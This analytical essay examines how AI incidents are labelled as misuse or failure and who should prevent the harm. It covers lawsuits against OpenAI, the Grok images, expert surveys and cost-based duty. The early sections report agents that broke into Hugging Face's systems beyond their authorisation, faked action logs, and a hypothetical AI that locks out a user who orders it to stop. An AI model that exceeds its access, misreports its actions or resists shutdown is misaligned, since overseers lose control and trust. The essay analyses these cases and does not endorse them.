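| **Siva Kumar and colleagues** | Unintentional failure, since no adversary subverted the models | Unintentional failure |
| **Slattery and colleagues** | Caused by AI, intentional | Caused by AI or by the people who set up the test, with intent unclear |
| **Allmendinger and colleagues** | System safety | System safety |
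| **Young and Leveson** | Unauthorised access to an outside system | The same hazard |

The first row depends on whose standard applies, as it did for the cleaning robot that disables its own vision. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing systems outside its task, and that this probing became more common as training continued. The agents' conduct was therefore consistent with OpenAI's rewards but not with its intentions.

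The classification of the Mythos 5 case is disputable because Shah and colleagues interpret knowledge so broadly. The model had access to evidence that the internet was real, and it considered that possibility in its reasoning before dismissing it. It arguably knew that it was harming someone on this broad reading, but not on a narrow one.

The OECD's incident monitor, whose explanations are AI-generated, has given three different causes for the Hugging Face attack. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes it to a malfunction during testing. Four days later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gave the cause as "malfunction and unauthorized use". In September, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which also covers agents that took over a German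 programming site, changed this to "malfunction and misuse". If misuse means use by a person who intends harm, nothing in OpenAI's or METR's account of Hugging Face supports the last label. The monitor's entry on Anthropic, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), says the models malfunctioned because test environments were misconfigured, but people had made the configuration error.

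The facts needed to choose a label can also emerge late. According to the timeline in the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models on 21 July. A coder who classified the incident between those dates could reasonably have assumed a human attacker. Starting with the hazard has a practical advantage here, because Hugging Face had to lock the intruder out whether it was a person or a model.

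### Whether an AI system can intend harm

Slattery and colleagues can call the attack intentional because their definition requires only that an outcome was expected in pursuit of a goal. The agents fit that definition, since they tried one route after another, divided the work among themselves and abandoned approaches that failed. Calling this behaviour goal-directed is useful because it helps us predict that closing one route may not be enough to stop them, as OpenAI discovered in July.

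Pursuing a goal is different from wanting to do damage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent, and that a Hugging Face employee who helped analyse the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both statements may be correct, but they do not make the break-in unintentional. A student who breaks into an examiner's office to read the marking scheme doesn't want to do damage, but does intend to break in. Scott and Yampolskiy's level "intentional without malice" would describe the student, and also the agents if the scale applied to AI systems.

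The agents' reasoning also contained evidence that the attack was off limits. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another declined to take part, and a third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but carried on exploring them. Wijk and colleagues found that such reservations very rarely changed what agents did, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, to save time.

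Criminal law requires more than goal-directed behaviour. A court must find purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence in a person, or sometimes in a company through its staff. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, punishes anyone who intentionally gains access to a computer without authorisation. An AI system is not a legal person in American or European law, so a court cannot convict it. A prosecutor would probably need evidence that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in, and neither report describes any. Whether people were careless to resume the tests on 7 July is a separate question, which cannot be answered from the agents' reasoning.

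Lawmakers can avoid deciding whether a model has a mind by describing its conduct. SB 53, for example, covers a model that does something that would be theft or extortion if a person had done it.

Asking whether a machine is hostile can also distract from the causes of harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even catastrophic harm requires neither consciousness nor hostility, because a badly specified objective or an unsafe decision to deploy a system may be enough. The July attack is a much smaller example. Hundreds of agents entered another company's systems because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them.

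An incident database could therefore reserve its "intent" field for people and describe the system's behaviour separately. For the Hugging Face incident, it might record that no person intended the break-in, and that agents pursued access they described in their reasoning as unauthorised. The second statement depends on good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools among what investigators may need, and recommends what developers should keep.

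Even full records can mislead, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Wijk and colleagues also found faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out others that were harder to spot.

### A malicious person who loses control

Nobody meant harm in the July cases, but a system could also start by following a malicious person's orders and then pursue a different aim. Suppose a minister asks an AI system to help him seize power. It cuts off his rivals' communications, as he asked, and takes control of the ministry's computers to carry out the plan. When he orders it to stop, it locks him out and uses the computers for an aim nobody gave it.

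The minister meant harm from the beginning. Whether the system acted against human intentions depends on whose intentions we consider. At first it did what the minister wanted, but if the provider had trained it to refuse to help with coups, it was already acting against the provider's intentions. After it locked the minister out, it was acting against the intentions of both the minister and the provider.

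The minister was one of the victims of the system's disobedience and did not use it to cause harm, so this is not an exploited failure. Classifying by human intent would make the whole episode misuse, while classifying by the last preventable step might make it misalignment. Labelling each step, as suggested for the Cline attack, would record both the misuse and the misalignment.

Choosing a remedy is harder than choosing a label. Denying the minister access would have prevented both the coup and the loss of control. Making the system obey its user more reliably would have prevented only the loss of control, and would have given the minister a better chance of taking over the country.

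### Does alignment make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this conflict is general. They write about AGI in a strong sense, meaning AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work, and call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Their argument has four steps:

1. A misaligned AGI might well try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal.
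2. An aligned AGI would serve the people who control it, and some of them may have terrible goals.
3. Those people could not carry out their plans reliably with a system that did not follow them.
4. Methods that make a system follow people more reliably can therefore reduce the danger of takeover while increasing the danger of misuse.

They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they think some alignment methods could in principle avoid doing so.

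The first step is the most speculative. Critics object that a moderate amount of power may serve a goal as well as an extreme amount, and that trying to overpower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that more power would always help with a goal without limits, such as maximising pleasure. Another objection is that AGI may follow a collection of habits learned in training instead of one consistent goal. They answer that it would probably still be able to plan, and that training selects useful habits, which could include seeking power. They consider the argument credible but do not claim that it has been established.

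The Hugging Face attack slightly supports the first step. Of the 100 agents whose reasons Wijk and colleagues classified, 66 had a broad interest in obtaining login details or shared computing resources, which could help with many tasks. But they were trying to pass a test, and many turned to other work when the attack produced nothing useful. Concluding that agents would try to rule humanity would require much more evidence.

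The third step is partly right. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, Claude made up passwords, which slowed the operators down, so a more reliable model would have served them better. But the campaign also depended on Claude doing what its users asked against its developer's wishes. A model that followed its developer more closely would have been less useful to the operators, though a malicious developer could make more use of it.

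A person who wants only disruption may not need much control either. They could release a large group of persistent agents onto a network without caring which systems the agents damaged. The third step is therefore stronger for a minister who wants to govern afterwards than for a vandal.

The second step depends on who has access to the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that no one could plausibly be trusted with sole control of AGI, and that if several people have access, any one of them might try to subjugate the rest. A simple calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Let a be the chance that a system follows its users, t the chance of a takeover if it does not, and u the chance of catastrophic misuse if it does. Then:

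total risk = (1 − a)t + au

Making the system more obedient raises a, which increases the total risk only if u is greater than t. If n people have access and each independently has a chance q of causing a catastrophe with an obedient system, then u = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses invented values for illustration, with t at 20% and q at 1 in 1,000.

| Who has access | Misuse risk if the system obeys (u) | Total risk if a = 50% | Total risk if a = 90% |
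|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1% | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 people | 63% | 41.6% | 58.9% |
| 1,000 people, with refusals that stop 99% of catastrophic attempts | 1% | 10.5% | 2.9% |

With these figures, greater obedience reduces the total risk if fewer than about 223 people have access and increases it if more do. If refusals work 99% of the time, 1,000 users pose about as much risk as ten would without refusals. The calculation leaves out people who use their own AI systems to stop an attacker, who would lower the risk from wide access. It also assumes that refusals still work against people who look for ways around them.

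Restricted access did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that led it, and none of them had to be malicious for the attack to happen.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest one measure that might reduce misalignment without helping criminals. In preliminary results, its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the software and standing instructions from its Codex coding product. The instructions tell the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, so they should constrain a malicious customer as well as a model that takes shortcuts. Someone who can rewrite the instructions, such as a malicious employee of the developer, could still get around them.

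## How the label affects who must prevent the harm

After someone is hurt, calling the cause "misuse" can be part of an argument over who should have prevented the harm. A company that blames misuse argues that the user should have behaved differently, while a victim who alleges a defect argues that the company should have built a safer product. Both arguments appear in recent lawsuits against OpenAI.

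### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts. He killed himself in 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT later encouraged Adam and helped him plan his death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, they accuse the company of designing a defective product that gave detailed suicide instructions to a minor, and of failing to warn parents about dangers it knew of.

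OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the suit, it attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm, and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts. OpenAI also says that Adam told the chatbot he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. The logs it cites are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

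OpenAI is using "misuse" in the broad legal sense, since nobody claims that Adam wanted to hurt anyone else or commit a crime. Such misuse usually shields a company from liability only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. The terms of service may hurt OpenAI's case as well as help it, because a company that forbids users to ask about suicide has evidently foreseen that some will. OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen this particular series of conversations. Defendants also often list alternative defences without committing themselves to all of them.

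The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." If he is right, ChatGPT worked as designed, and the danger was in the design rather than in a system failure. The plaintiffs argued the same about Tesla's Autopilot.

Neither label shows who could have prevented the death. Thubron reports that after the lawsuit OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. This suggests that the company could have introduced such a rule earlier, but the rule might not have saved Adam, since a teenager may give a false age or disguise a question. Many American courts limit the use of later improvements as proof of earlier fault, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

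As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence in this case. If the case reaches a jury, the words "in whole or in part" would allow jurors to divide responsibility, as the jury did between Tesla and the distracted driver.

### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI, claiming it is liable because of ChatGPT's alleged role in the shooting. The gunman plainly meant harm, so OpenAI can blame him without relying on the broad sense of "misuse".

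In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of these suits. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports two of its arguments: that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, saying that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The court had not ruled on that request, which appears to be the latest step.

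Only the first argument depends on the crime. If ChatGPT is not a product, strict product liability would not apply to the Florida shooting or to Adam Raine's death, whatever either user intended. The plaintiffs would then have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

The argument about factual information is more persuasive for some answers than for others. If a chatbot repeats something that is in any library, refusing to answer will probably prevent little harm. If a user has described a plan to kill people and the chatbot helps him refine it, the provider has a warning that a librarian lending a book would not have. The user's guilt is the same in both cases, but the provider had a much better chance to prevent the harm in the second. A court that looked only at the shooter's intent would miss this difference.

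### One user as victim and killer

In another case, both kinds of lawsuit rest on the same conversations. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his own estate sued separately in federal court.

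OpenAI argued that the federal suit was an improper attempt to litigate the same events in two courts. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed on 13 April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he found that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm, so both suits could continue. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether Soelberg misused it. The state court has since consolidated the mother's case with a dozen others that make product liability and consumer fraud claims against OpenAI.

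OpenAI could say that a third party's crime caused the mother's death and that the son misused the chatbot and harmed himself. But if the allegations are true, stopping ChatGPT from confirming a user's delusions would have addressed both deaths. The label affects who can sue and which defences apply more than it affects what OpenAI should have fixed.

State governments have also begun to sue OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026, and that many of their accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August. These suits accuse the company itself of breaking the law, so arguing that one user misused ChatGPT will probably help it less.

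### Sexualised images made with Grok

Many users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, clearly did something wrong, but regulators still focused on the company. Around the start of January 2026, people on the social network X, which xAI then owned, were asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

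X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, who are easier to identify. About five days later it announced a technical block, for subscribers as well, on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get it to make some of these images.

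Regulators did not accept that punishing users would be enough:

- **Britain:** Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content and taken proper steps to protect people from it.
- **California:** The attorney general sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop creating and distributing sexual images of people without their consent.
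- **European Union:** The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened proceedings on whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the network.

Opening an investigation into a company shows whom the regulator expects to answer for the risk, though it does not establish that the company broke the law. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Ofcom can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

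As with the scam letters, whether Grok failed depends on whether its maker meant it to refuse such requests. Either way, the same corporate group trained the model, offered it to the public and hosted the pictures. The group could change one system, while the police would have had to find each user, often after the victim had been humiliated.

### How experts assign responsibility

These disputes involve parties with a stake in the answer. For a less partisan view, Saeri and colleagues asked the 272 experts in their Delphi study who was responsible for addressing each of 24 AI risks. They defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

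- **Obligation:** how far someone should lead efforts to address the risk.
- **Capability:** how far they have the specialised skills and resources to do so.
- **Causal influence:** how far they cause or contribute to the harm.

Experts gave each group one score from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The table shows the general pattern of the median scores.

| Group | Responsibility |
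|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 for most risks |
| Deployers | Moderate to high for many risks |
| Users | Moderate at most in the study's results, though its discussion says "moderate to high" for many risks |
| Other people whom AI affects | 2–3 for most risks |

The responsibility scores for developers show no clear division between misuse and failure. The experts reached consensus, defined as at least 90% of scores falling within one point of the median, that developers bear high responsibility for most risks. Saeri and colleagues single out both malicious use and AI system safety as areas of agreement. Governments also scored highly across most risks, so the experts did not divide responsibility simply by whether the harm was deliberate.

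These ranges are too coarse to rule out smaller differences. A developer could score 4 for every misuse risk and 5 for every failure risk and still fit the first row. Experts can also reach the same score for different reasons. Suppose an expert would rate a developer's obligation, capability and causal influence at 5, 5 and 2 for fraud, and at 4, 4 and 4 for wrong medical advice. If the expert averages them, both risks get a 4, even though the developer contributes much less to the fraud. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would make the decisive difference.

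The experts' comments show some of the disagreement behind the scores. One said AI developers are like social media platforms, which should bear most of the responsibility for misinformation even though individuals choose to share it. Others blamed users, even for risks outside the malicious category. One of them was commenting on biased outputs, which people often treat as an unintended failure. This expert compared AI to a knife and argued that a manufacturer who had to answer for every stabbing would end up selling only blunt knives. Another objected that much toxic content comes from users who deliberately prod a chatbot for it.

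Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it. Their study is evidence of what AI risk specialists think is fair and practical, but the researchers did not ask which measures would work. Among the experts whose type of organisation is listed, about 45% worked at universities and only 4% at frontier AI companies, so a panel with more developers might have given different scores.

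The same experts rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but mostly expected others to prevent the harm. A developer that delays a release to improve its safeguards bears the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many groups share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others. They conclude that developers and governments should keep primary responsibility, with deployers and users as additional layers of protection.

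### What companies tell investors

Companies' filings offer some evidence about which harms they treat as their problem. American securities law requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk when the incident began and did not do so by its next regular filing.

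The share was 42% for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 33% (263 of 796 incidents) for system failures. In most of the fraud cases, a user or another outsider misused an AI system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on who bears the loss. The victims of such deepfake advertisements lose money, but the company rarely does, partly because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. A company's own faulty system is more likely to cost it money through recalls, lawsuits or lost customers. By this explanation, companies tend not to pay for harms they label as somebody else's misuse, so they are less likely to mention those harms in their filings.

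Fraud is only one kind of malicious use, however, and the others do not follow a single pattern.

| Type of incident | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Between 30% and 42% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 42% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 97% (62 of 64) |
| System failures | 33% (263 of 796) |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 100% (65 of 65) |

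The first three rows all fall under malicious actors and misuse, but their shares range from at most 42% to 97%. The last row does not require anyone to intend harm, and companies missed every incident in it. Whether the harm falls on the public at large seems to predict disclosure better than whether someone intended it.

The gap between fraud and system failures also does not show that the misuse label causes companies to disclose less, because the two groups of incidents may involve different companies. Suppose one company discloses every incident and another discloses only half, whether the incident is a fraud or a failure. If the first company accounts for 34 of 100 failures, the second leaves half of the other 66 undisclosed, or 33. If the first accounts for only 16 of 100 frauds, the second leaves half of the other 84 undisclosed, or 42. These invented figures reproduce the gap exactly,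 even though the label has no effect on either company.

Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% at Meta, and Tesla accounted for all 36 of the disclosed system failures from 2016 to 2019. Allmendinger and colleagues compared system failures with harms to society, such as disinformation, within the same companies, but this comparison did not cover fraud.

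Timing could also affect the comparison, because companies have disclosed far more AI risks since ChatGPT's release. The share of all incidents missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so a type of harm that was more common in earlier years would show a higher share missed. The comparison also does not cleanly separate intended from unintended harm, because the "system failures" include attacks on AI systems.

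Disclosure is also only indirect evidence about prevention, because a company can warn investors about fraud and do little to stop it, or work hard to stop it without mentioning it in a filing. Disclosure may still encourage prevention in some industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. In their AI examples, companies mostly acted after pressure from courts, regulators or the press. Meta, for instance, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

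### Assigning the duty by cost

Another way to choose who must prevent a harm is to pick the party that can prevent the most of it at a given cost. Economists who study law call this party the "cheapest cost avoider". The user's intent can affect the figures used to compare the parties, but the comparison does not start from whether the harm is labeled misuse or failure.

Suppose a provider runs an image generator on its own servers, and people use it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The provider could add a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and prevents $70 million of harm. The police could instead pursue the users, which would cost $40 million and prevent $30 million of harm. The useful figure is the net benefit:

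net benefit = harm prevented − cost

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's safeguard | $20 million | $70 million | $50 million |
| Policing users | $40 million | $30 million | −$10 million |

The provider should have the duty, even though the users intend the harm. Combining the safeguard with policing would prevent at most $100 million of harm and cost $60 million, for a net benefit of at most $40 million, which is less than the safeguard achieves alone. The net benefit would be even lower if the police mostly caught people whom the safeguard would have stopped anyway.

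The calculation concerns only who should do most to prevent the harm. The users may still be guilty, and a country may prosecute them because they deserve punishment or because victims want justice.

The provider may not add the safeguard voluntarily, because it would pay the $20 million while other people suffer the $70 million of harm. If it expects to pay no compensation or fines, it saves money by doing nothing. A legal duty, or liability for most of the harm, would give it a reason to add the safeguard. A rule that excused the provider whenever a user meant harm would remove that reason in the cases where the safeguard is most useful.

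Now suppose the provider lets anyone download the model and run it on their own computer. Users can remove the safeguard, so it prevents only $5 million of harm but still costs $20 million, a net loss of $15 million. Policing users now prevents more harm per dollar than the safeguard does, 75 cents compared with 25 cents. But policing also costs more than the harm it prevents, so moving the duty from the provider to the police would not solve the problem.

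Users' intent affects how many of them remove the safeguard. Someone who makes a harmful image carelessly will probably leave it on, while someone who wants such images has a reason to remove it. If the safeguard works only on people who leave it on, the fall in prevented harm from $70 million to $5 million means that they account for about 7% of the harm it used to prevent. The safeguard would be worth its cost again if they accounted for more than 29%, or just over $20 million. A provider of a downloadable model therefore needs to know whether it is planning mainly for careless users or determined ones.

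Someone else may be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. If websites could spend $10 million to detect and remove the images and prevent $25 million of harm, the net benefit would be $15 million, and the websites should probably have the duty.

Before release, the provider could also choose to keep the model on its own servers, where the safeguard would again prevent $70 million of harm for $20 million. But researchers and businesses would lose the benefits of running their own copies. If those benefits were worth $25 million, keeping the model on the servers would have a net benefit of $25 million, which is better than releasing it and relying on websites to remove the images. If they were worth $45 million, the net benefit would be only $5 million, and releasing the model would be better. The provider has to make this comparison before release because it cannot recall copies that people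 have already downloaded.
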